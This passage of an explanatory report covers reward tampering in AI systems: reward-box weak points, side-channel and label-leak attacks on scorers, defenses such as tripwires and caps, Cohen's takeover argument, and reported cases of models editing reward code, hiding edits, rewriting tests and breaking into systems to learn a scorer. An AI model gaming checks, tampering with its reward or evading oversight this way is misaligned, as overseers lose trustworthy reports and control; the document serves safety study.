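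The box can receive false information even when its sensors work as designed. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess with something opaque. Everitt and colleagues give an example with a faulty sensor, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and it stops driving.

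The display is a weak point because the observed reward is whatever number reaches the agent. Amodei and colleagues suggest a toy experiment on an Atari game in which the agent might be able to change the displayed score without changing the real score. A reward box could reveal any change by attaching a digital signature, a code that nobody else can produce. But something at the agent's end has to check the signature, and the agent may be able to tamper with that check.

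Finally, an agent could reach the box through the people who maintain it. Heinisch introduced the box to replace Bob, but somebody still has to install it, repair it and correct its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, expects a superintelligent system to try to get past its security through third parties. If it realised that its designers had restricted its access on purpose, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. The agent could then deceive or threaten the technician who has the key to the box, as it could Bob, but it would need to do so only once.

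### What one number can give away

Even if all these parts were secure, the agent would still see the reward. Machine-learning contests are the clearest example of how much this can reveal, because their scoring systems closely resemble a reward box. The organisers publish a set of test examples but hide the correct labels. A contestant submits predictions and gets back a single score.

Many contests use log-loss, which punishes a prediction according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. For $N$ yes/no labels $y_i$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and predicted probabilities of yes $u_i$, it is

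$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\ln\prod_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\,y_i}(1-u_i)^{1-y_i}$$

A lower score is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

Suppose there are three hidden labels, and the contestant submits 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17. These numbers are not guesses about the labels. If all three answers are no, the contestant gave the correct answers probabilities of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/17, which multiply to 1/255. Changing the first answer to yes multiplies this product by 2, because 2/3 is twice 1/3. A yes in second place multiplies it by 4, and a yes in third place by 16. The score is therefore

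$$3L=\ln 255-(\ln 2)\,(y_1+2y_2+4y_3)$$

The expression in the last bracket is a binary number that takes a different value from 0 to 7 for each possible set of labels, so each set has its own score.

| Labels | Exact score | To one decimal | To a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.847 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.616 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.385 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.154 | 1.2 | 1 |
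| 0, 0, 1 | 0.923 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.692 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.461 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.230 | 0.2 | 0 |

A contestant who sees a score of 0.692 knows that the labels are 1, 0, 1. Rounding scores to one decimal place doesn't hide the labels, because neighbouring scores are 0.231 apart. Rounding to whole numbers hides more, because four sets of labels then share the score 1. But the contestant can respond with more extreme predictions, such as 21/22, 441/442 and 194,481/194,482. The eight possible scores are then slightly more than 1 apart, so they still differ after rounding to whole numbers.

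*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proved that one score can reveal any number of labels if the computer works with unlimited precision. With the standard 64-bit numbers that real computers use, the paper's single-score method always recovered the whole set when there were up to 10 labels, and never did when there were more than 47. Using more scores overcame this limit on a set of 25,000 film reviews, where one score revealed 49 percent of the labels and 5,000 scores revealed all of them, with about 53 milliseconds of computing.

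Adding random noise to the score did not fully protect the labels. A single score still revealed 12 labels when the errors were up to about 1 percent of the score, and 6 when they were about as large as the score itself. Several scores were again enough to recover all the labels.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this kind of leak in a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three classes and could ask for up to five scores a day. Whitehill submitted predictions designed to reveal a few labels at a time, at first one or four and later six. After 98 rounds he knew all 512 labels, which gave him a perfect score and fourth place out of 848. He had never trained a classifier or downloaded the images.

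The scoring system had not changed, so this was reward gaming rather than tampering. It still shows that a leak alone can be enough. Learning the labels did not itself raise the score, but Whitehill could then submit them as his predictions.

The limit of five scores a day slowed the attack to about three weeks but did not stop it. Rounding the scores was more effective in a simulation where the contest scored an unknown quarter of 2,048 examples. Whitehill's method got 93.6 percent of the labels right when scores had five decimal places, but only 38.8 percent when they had one, a little better than the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The organisers of the real contest used a better defence, basing the final ranking on a larger set that included examples the public score had never covered. Whitehill fell to 225th place in that ranking.

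In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) limit feedback by showing a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. They prove that the displayed score stays close to the true quality of the best submission, with an error that grows very slowly as submissions accumulate. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Many copies of an AI agent that share what they learn would cause the same problem.

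These defences don't suit a reward box well. An agent that learns by trial and error needs to know when it has done slightly better or worse, and the Ladder hides these small differences. A reward of only 0 or 1 reveals at most one bit per step, but that still allows up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. However, an agent may have a harder task than Whitehill, who knew the scoring formula and only had to find the labels. If the reward function is hidden, the agent would have to work out both.

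### Finding a channel by trial and error

Lampson and Kocher understood the machines they wrote about, but an agent might find a side channel without that understanding if it can try many things and repeat whatever raises its score. Some evidence for this comes from experiments on evolved hardware, in which a program generates many random circuit designs, tests them on a real chip, keeps the best and makes small changes to them for the next round.

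In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used this method to find a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He gave the circuit no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure the tones. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the rest, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They must have influenced it through some physical effect that the chip's designers had tried to keep out of its logic.

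In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. As Amodei and colleagues retell it, the circuit developed into a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The test only measured whether the output was regular, and the search found a source of regular signals outside the circuit without being given any information about the computer.

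*AutoCAT*, by Mulong Luo and colleagues (2022), applied reinforcement learning to a side channel closer to Kocher's. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When two programs share a cache, one can push out the other's data, and the second program can then measure that its next access takes longer. Luo and colleagues turned this into a game in which an agent chose memory accesses, saw how long they took and earned a reward for guessing another program's secret. The agent found attacks on various cache designs without being given their details. One attack was new and evaded a method that defenders used to detect such attacks.

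A year later, Jiaxun Cui and colleagues trained attackers and detectors against each other in *MACTA*. The detectors learned to recognise an attack that was not in their training, but the attackers also learned to evade an unfamiliar detector.

AutoCAT is limited evidence because its agent discovered new sequences of actions within a known kind of channel. Caches were already known to leak through timing, and the game rewarded the agent for using the leak. Thompson's and Bird and Layzell's searches found channels that nobody had pointed out, but those searches had trials that were easy to repeat thousands of times and a score that could rise a little at a time. A reward box also gives an agent a score by design. If partial tampering raises the displayed number even slightly, the agent can tell that it is on the right track.

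### Making the box harder to reach

The oldest defence is isolation, and it has worked at least once. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules to make interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy recounts that one rule did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of their proposers. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for every success. Lenat responded by separating the code that assigned ratings from the code Eurisko could modify.

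Amodei and colleagues recommend combining a sandbox, an enclosed environment that keeps the agent's program away from the reward signal, with careful testing and, where possible, mathematical proofs that parts of the code are correct. These measures block direct access and many ordinary bugs, though they don't expect to catch every bug this way. The sensors also remain exposed. Yampolskiy thinks hiding or hardwiring the reward function will probably work for systems below human level. He expects it to backfire with superintelligent ones, partly because they could break the security and partly because an agent without access to its reward function may be less capable.

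Encryption can hide the reward function in storage and conceal a message on its way to the box. It does not help against a picture held in front of the camera, because the camera encrypts the picture just as it would the real scene. It also does not usually protect the computation itself, because the box normally has to decrypt its program to run it. Kocher's attack worked on machines that were using strong encryption. The reward must also become readable before the agent can learn from it.

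Yampolskiy considers a more lenient design in which the agent may change its reward function, but the function returns to its original form after a short time. This would undo a single accidental change, but an agent could make the change last by repeating it after each reset.

A cap on the reward limits what an agent can gain by tampering. In the earlier example where a failed attempt ends all reward, an agent with 1,000 steps left needed a 71 percent chance of success when the reward was capped at 1 per step. If tampering could raise the reward to about $10^{16}$ per step, as in one of Majha and colleagues' simulations, a chance of about 7 in $10^{17}$ would be enough.

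The cap has to be somewhere tampering can't remove it, for example in a connection to the agent that can carry only numbers from 0 to 1. As Amodei and colleagues note, the cap won't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. They suggest the designer might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. If the total can't exceed 500 and honest work would earn 700, tampering offers only a quicker or surer way to reach 500. But then the agent has no reason to keep working once it reaches 500.

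They also propose combining several rewards, for instance by building the same reward function in different physical forms and using the lowest result. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each of three boxes, and these chances are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of corrupting all three. But the chances are not independent if the agent can fool all three boxes by putting one false scene in front of their cameras.

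Tripwires are apparent weaknesses that the designer deliberately leaves in the box and monitors, so that the agent can be stopped if it tries to exploit one. If nine of ten apparent weaknesses are tripwires and the agent picks one at random, it will be caught nine times out of ten. But Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the tripwires and choose a less obvious route.

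This record fits Everitt and colleagues' judgement that isolation and encryption will not "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities". Each defence closes some routes and leaves others open, and Lampson doubted that every channel could be listed, so a designer can seldom be sure none remain. But defenders can improve their boxes, and a capable agent has to find a flaw before the drawbacks of trying outweigh the reward.

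That search can be almost certain to fail even when the flaw is real. Suppose a 20-bit code opens the box, and a wrong guess reveals nothing. There are 1,048,576 possible codes, so an agent with 1,000 guesses has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. But if the box's response time changes with each correct bit, the agent can test the bits separately and needs at most 20 guesses.

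## Would a trained AI system want the number on the display?

The case against the reward box assumes an agent that maximises its observed reward, as AIXI does by definition. Training a real AI system, however, might produce one that pursues diamonds or tidy offices and doesn't care about the number on the display. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably come to pursue the number anyway. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that trained systems usually won't.

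### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so the thought experiment sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want.

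The agent still has to receive the number. Suppose a camera points at the display, and a program reads the digits in the picture and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent then has at least two explanations for the rewards it has received:

- **The box hypothesis.** The reward equals the number that the box displays.
- **The camera hypothesis.** The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

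As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are identical. Both hypotheses predict the past data $D$ equally well, so the data leave their relative probability where it started:

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid D)}{P(\text{box}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

More experience of the same kind doesn't help the agent tell the two hypotheses apart, but which one is true greatly affects what it should do. Under the box hypothesis, it has to improve the world, while under the camera hypothesis it could hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it.

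The agent can also use a sheet of paper to test which hypothesis is correct. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent puts a sheet with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The camera passes on whatever number is in front of it, so the agent receives 0.9 and can discard the box hypothesis.

This result isn't an artifact of the set-up. The agent can change the number after it leaves the box, but any reward it receives must still pass through the last stage of transmission. The agent may therefore conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

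A rational agent will run the test only if the answer is worth more than the test costs. As an illustration, let $q$ be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, $h$ the reward per step from honest work, $T$ the number of steps left, and $c$ the reward it loses by testing. If the camera hypothesis is true and the agent can hold up a 1 from then on, it gains $1-h$ per step. The test is worthwhile when

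$$q\,(1-h)\,T>c$$

With $h=0.7$, $c=1$ and 1,000 steps left, an agent that gives the camera hypothesis more than a 1-in-300 chance should run the test. With only five steps left, it would need to be 67 percent sure. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that shouldn't bother testing because it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

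### What the argument assumes

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out so strongly convinced of the box hypothesis that it ignores the camera hypothesis.
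4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some of them would give it lasting control over its reward. Cohen expects this to require taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would stop it.

Assumptions 1 to 4 are enough to conclude that the agent will test the hypotheses and then try to control what the camera sees. Assumptions 5 and 6 are needed only for the further conclusion that it will succeed.

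Each of the first four assumptions can fail. Cohen has designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. Assumption 4 can fail for an agent that looks only a few rewards ahead, as in the five-step example.

Assumption 3 is the hardest to judge because it depends on the agent's task. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated chess game. The program also can't easily test the more complicated hypothesis by moving pawns. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers for its job, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

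The last two assumptions explain why Cohen considers a takeover even though a sheet of paper would seem to be enough. People who saw the paper would switch the agent off, and it would lose all its later rewards. An agent with a long horizon would also spend resources on small improvements in security, for example to raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for a million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Because tampering could lead to a shutdown, Cohen doubts that the argument applies to moderately advanced agents that could not prevent one. But the threat of shutdown can deter these agents only if people would notice the tampering.

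### Why moving or hiding the box doesn't help

If the designer replaces the camera with a cable, the agent can distinguish the number inside the box from the number that arrives at its end of the cable, and these two numbers have also always agreed. Moving the box to another building doesn't help, because it only makes the cable longer. Hiding the box's program doesn't help either, because the agent can still form hypotheses about each stage the number passes through.

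The designer could also try to teach the agent which hypothesis is right. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding papers with numbers on them in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those numbers don't count. Cohen replied that the designer would need a signal to tell the agent this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a revised hypothesis, that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which also fits everything it has experienced. The revised hypothesis is somewhat more complicated, so it may start with a lower probability. Cohen would like to see research on whether enough complications of this kind could make an agent disregard the camera hypothesis.

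Physical protections such as locks and tamper-proof cables can make assumptions 4 and 5 false for a particular agent, but they don't make the box hypothesis more likely.

Cohen doesn't rule out simply instructing an agent to make the world better, but says he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions as the sentence intends. Today's language models largely follow written instructions, but they learn this partly through training in which people or programs grade their answers, so the question of what they have learned to pursue remains.

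### Reward as a training signal

In the interview, Hear This Idea's hosts put to Cohen the objection from Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). It starts from what reward does in common training methods. A neural network $\pi$ with adjustable weights $w$ receives a situation $s$ and gives a probability to each action $a$. The system tries an action, a reward $R$ follows, and the training program adjusts the weights. In the simplest method of this kind, the adjustment is

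$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s)$ is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the action just taken. The reward and the step size $\alpha$ together set how large that change is, so an action that brings a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations.

AIXI chooses its actions by the rewards it expects, but in this update the reward is only a multiplier that the training program applies afterwards. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it at all. Whether a trained network seeks reward therefore depends on how the adjustments have changed it, and can't be inferred from the definition of reinforcement learning alone.

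An agent learning to push diamonds into a goal area gets a reward when a diamond goes in, so training strengthens whatever in the network helped it recognise diamonds and push them. Suppose the agent later learns that stepping on a certain square would change its reward function. Its training has never rewarded it for stepping there, or for acting on thoughts about reward. If it has come to pursue diamonds, the square is of no use to it, and may even be a threat, because further training with a changed reward function could make it stop pursuing diamonds.

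Whether an agent is ever rewarded for tampering during training depends partly on chance. If an untrained agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in any given episode and trains for 10,000 episodes, there is only about a 1 percent chance that it ever tampers and gets rewarded for it. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show that an agent will discover tampering, because they typically require it to try every action in every situation repeatedly. No agent can do that in the real world, where some actions would destroy it.

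Training selects for reward, but that doesn't imply that the systems that survive it are reward seekers. If reward and diamonds always go together in training, selection favours a diamond seeker just as strongly. The past data can't distinguish an agent that cares about diamonds from one that cares about reward, just as they can't distinguish the box from the camera in Cohen's ambiguity. Cohen's agent is uncertain about its goal and experiments to settle the question, whereas Turner's agent already has a goal and has no need to experiment.

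### The replies

Cohen first answers that much of the dispute is about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. In his view, both describe the same system, which violates assumption 3. The remaining substantive question is how often training produces such a strong bias.

He thinks it will be rare in agents that have to learn new tasks as they go. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of different video games, each 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of every game to find out what counts as success. It therefore needs some observation that it treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on the screen. That observation arrives through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. For an assistant that talks to people, the observation might be the words "perfect, that's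 great", and the agent could interfere with what its microphone picks up.

This argument is convincing when applied to agents that take their goals from a signal of this kind. It is less convincing for an agent that uses the score only as a clue to what the game's designer wanted, since such an agent has no reason to fake the clue.

Cohen also argues that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. The hosts objected that evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet few people pursue that as a goal. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what has really happened, so sperm banks haven't existed long enough to change human motives. A training program with a good model of the world could test an agent on imagined situations, including ones with sperm banks, and correct it before it encountered them in reality.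 His reply depends on future training methods being much more thorough than evolution, and he accepts that a poor selection process may produce an agent that doesn't try to get reward.

The answer depends partly on how the system was trained. *MONA* (2025) includes a grid called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent has to push a block into a hole. It earns 1 when a block goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block enter the hole, but there are two blocks, and the agent can push one in front of the camera to collect the reward more than once. A second reward is therefore worth a detour of up to 100 steps. *MONA* creates the agent by value iteration, which calculates the value of every situation by working backwards from the rewards, so the agent doesn't have to stumble on the trick and no habit of honest work can get in the way. Turner's objection has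 little force against an agent that plans like this, but much more against a large neural network that has met only a tiny fraction of the situations it could face.

Tampering can also become a habit in a system that has no general desire for reward. If the chance of tampering in the earlier example is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the agent will tamper about ten times on average in 10,000 episodes, even without counting the effect of reinforcement. Each success then makes tampering more likely. The same update that builds a habit of pushing diamonds builds a habit of stepping on the square, and neither habit requires the agent to think about reward.

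Language models are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may start reinforcement learning already able to think "the grader will probably check this". An agent that starts from nothing would first have to discover that it has a reward. If such thoughts lead to higher scores, training will strengthen them.

### Looking for a motive

One way to study why a model exploits a flaw is to vary how much it gives up by behaving honestly. Researchers had three language models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, play tic-tac-toe on a 6-by-6 board against a very strong program. A model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. Each model first read the game's code and played a practice game, so it knew about the possible exploits and its opponent's strength. In the official game, it could cheat or buy a hint that gave the best next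 move. The researchers ran 20 games at each hint price.

As the penalty for a hint rose, all three models asked for hints less and cheated more. At a penalty of 11 points they almost never asked, since a win with one hint would then score −1, the same as a loss. At every penalty, Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Smaller models, such as o3-mini, often asked for hints even when a hint lowered the score as much as losing would.

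The more capable models responded to points much as the threshold calculations for an ideal agent would predict. But their instructions told them to get the highest score they could, so a model that wanted only to follow its instructions, and gave little weight to the rules of the game, would have done the same. The points were also not the reward used to train the models.

The researchers also restarted some of o3's games from just before and just after each action, 20 times each, to see which action made o3 more likely to cheat. It was an early attempt to read the opponent's code, even though the attempt failed because the researchers had made the code unreadable. They had no clear explanation for this. Since o3 had learned almost nothing useful, the result looks more like a model continuing in a direction it has already taken than one recalculating how to earn points. However, the result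 comes from only four games, and GPT-5 did not show the effect.

Other researchers look for reasoning about the grader, the person or program that scores the model's work. OpenAI defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example to avoid modification.

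*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two versions of a model from the same line as o3 for reward-seeking. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and their final action was aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, then, they aimed an action at the grader without openly reasoning about it. Because the tests were designed to bring out reward-seeking, these figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, Anthropic, also speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it.

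Training for capability seems to encourage such reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. It reports that metagaming increased during a part of o3's capability training that came before any safety training. In a related experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than two versions from earlier in training, possibly because of safety training. But when OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capability training, reasoning about the reward process increased again. OpenAI has not examined this result in depth.

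The models' written reasoning is difficult to interpret. "To get a high reward, I should do X" may express a desire for reward or be a loose way of saying "to do this well". A model may write it because it has read many texts in which AI systems talk like that, or because problems so often appear in school exercises that are marked. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that the test rewards obedience. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes long chains of reasoning about what the designers would want the model to think they want, which permit nearly any interpretation of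 the model's motive.

A LessWrong post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, goes further and doubts that the behaviour has any goal behind it. It argues that a model pursuing a goal, even one as low as convincing a "dumb judge" that the user is satisfied, would change course when its behaviour plainly failed to serve that goal. In the author's experience, Claude Opus almost never changes course, as if it were obeying an urge.

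An experiment can test whether a model is trying to please its grader by changing what the model believes about the grader. If it is, its behaviour should change to fit the new belief, whereas a fixed habit should stay the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses this approach, instilling opposing beliefs by further training on synthetic documents. In a reply to the sceptical post, one of the researchers presents the study as more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. A reader of the paper asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust such documents, which would make it less reliable if developers began to use it in training.

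Evidence from inside a network avoids some of the problems with relying on what a model writes. The same study cites work by Anthropic in which a model's unwritten reasoning about graders increased over the course of training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a written sentence because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. It still doesn't show what the model wants the reward for. A student who studies the examiner's habits may care about the mark, a career or pleasing a parent, and will write much the same answers in each case.

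### How much of the argument is left?

Turner's objection doesn't apply to an agent that plans to maximise reward, so it doesn't affect Heinisch's remark about AIXI. It also doesn't refute Cohen's argument as applied to agents that judge their success by some observable signal and have the time and freedom to experiment.

The threshold calculations don't predict the behaviour of other trained systems. A 2.4 percent chance of getting into the box may be enough to justify an attempt for a reward maximiser with 1,000 steps left, but it won't motivate a system that isn't trying to raise the number. A box is more useful against such a system because the system is unlikely to search for a hidden flaw. The box's main purpose is to keep tampering from succeeding during training, before it can become a habit. This is easier than resisting a determined attacker, but a small leak can still matter if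 training runs through millions of episodes and reinforces every success.

Even a system that doesn't value the number for its own sake may have a reason to interfere with the box. The number determines how training changes the system, so a system that wants to keep its present goals could try to control the box. A cap on the reward would not deter it, because it isn't seeking a high score.

Current language models don't clearly belong to either group. They were not built as reward maximisers, and nobody has shown that they value reward for its own sake. But some reason about their graders without being asked to, and act on their conclusions. A designer who relies on a system being indifferent to the display would need evidence that this particular system is indifferent, and reading its reasoning is not enough.

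## Have AI systems tampered with their own scoring, and does isolating the scorer stop them?

Language models have tampered with the programs that score them, both in experiments that gave them an opportunity to and in ordinary tests of their abilities. Isolating the scorer has stopped most of this tampering where researchers have tried it. But isolation does much less against reward gaming, and it doesn't stop agents from looking for the scorer. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, mainly to learn how their own scorer worked.

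A scorer is the practical counterpart of a reward box. On a coding task, it is usually a program that runs the agent's code, compares the output with the expected answers and reports a score. Developers have often kept it on the same machine as the agent, where the agent can read or edit it. Much of the early evidence therefore comes from models that were barely separated from the scorer.

### A model that edited its own reward code

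In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic described the first experiment known to show a language model going from mild gaming to reward tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that each rewarded some form of cheating. Early tasks rewarded the model for echoing the user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the part that set its reward.

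These tasks progress from reward gaming (echoing the user) to input tampering (altering the checklist) to reward-function tampering (editing the reward code). The researchers never trained the model on the final task, so any tampering there had to come from what it had learned before.

The model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 per 100,000, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been even 3 per 100,000, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of making no attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

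The researchers then trained the model not to be sycophantic, and it tampered much less often but did not stop. Training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

In this artificial set-up, the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic made no claim about how the models of the time would behave in realistic conditions. The model could also edit the reward code, so the experiment tested whether it would tamper and gives little evidence of whether it could get into a closed box.

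### Frontier models in ordinary tests

A year later, models were tampering without any such preparation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had been testing them on software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how they tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, getting hold of the answers or using other loopholes. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3:

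- One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer so that it could check the result. o3's program found that answer in the running scorer and returned it without doing the calculation. It also switched off a step that the scorer needed to measure time properly, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.
- In another run, o3 redefined what "equal" meant, so that every comparison between its output and the correct answer came out true.
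- On a task about programming contests, o3 replaced the scorer with a stand-in that always reported success.

The last two cases are reward-function tampering, and interfering with the timing is input tampering. Taking the scorer's own answer is reward gaming that uses a leak, as Whitehill did in the Kaggle contest. One program by o3 therefore combined gaming with tampering.

o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which comes to about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it happened in every run. METR suggests that a visible scorer may be part of the reason. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agents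 used different supporting software, so the comparison can't show how much visibility mattered.

These percentages also mix tampering with gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate. It asks researchers to report whether the model could inspect the scoring code and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. METR's figures are also probably too low. Its staff looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model flag suspicious runs, and each method missed cases that the other found.

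When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently said its actions were what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. When the prompt described that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

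METR had paid human experts to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The experts had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions they used them.

The scores in METR's tests did not feed into any training, so o3 received no reward for raising them. METR takes the behaviour as a sign that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating increased its reward. That fits both a model whose goal is high scores and one that has only acquired a habit of cheating.

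### Hiding the tests

To measure how much access to the tests matters, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied that access while keeping the coding tasks the same. It used existing tasks but changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a program has to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Models were told to follow the instructions over the tests and to leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that a model had cheated.

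With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks taken from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter contest problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated on only 2.9 percent.

The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, and they redefined equality as o3 had done. Both methods change how the scorer judges an answer. The models also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, and code that counted how often a test had called the program and changed the answer accordingly. These last two methods are reward gaming, because the tests run exactly as written. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory tasks. GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of all four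 methods.

Zhong and colleagues then restricted the models' access to the tests. When models could read the tests but not change them, honest performance stayed high and models could no longer cheat by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing. Other methods remained possible, because a model that can read a test can still write code to suit it. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs general enough to allow for unexpected tests.

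Models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks when the tests were hidden. Like programmers, they use failed tests to find their mistakes.

Letting models submit several times and learn which tests had failed had a similar effect, raising their average success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent and their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

These results support hiding the scorer, but the rates count only passes. A rate near zero therefore shows that cheating rarely worked, but not whether the models stopped trying.

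A simpler measure also reduced cheating in some models. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person if they found an error. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Strict instructions to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory contest problems to 1 percent, compared with 92 percent under looser instructions. METR's instructions had almost no effect, perhaps because METR only told o3 what to avoid, while Zhong and colleagues gave models something else to do with a task they couldn't complete.

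### Locking the scorer and the data separately

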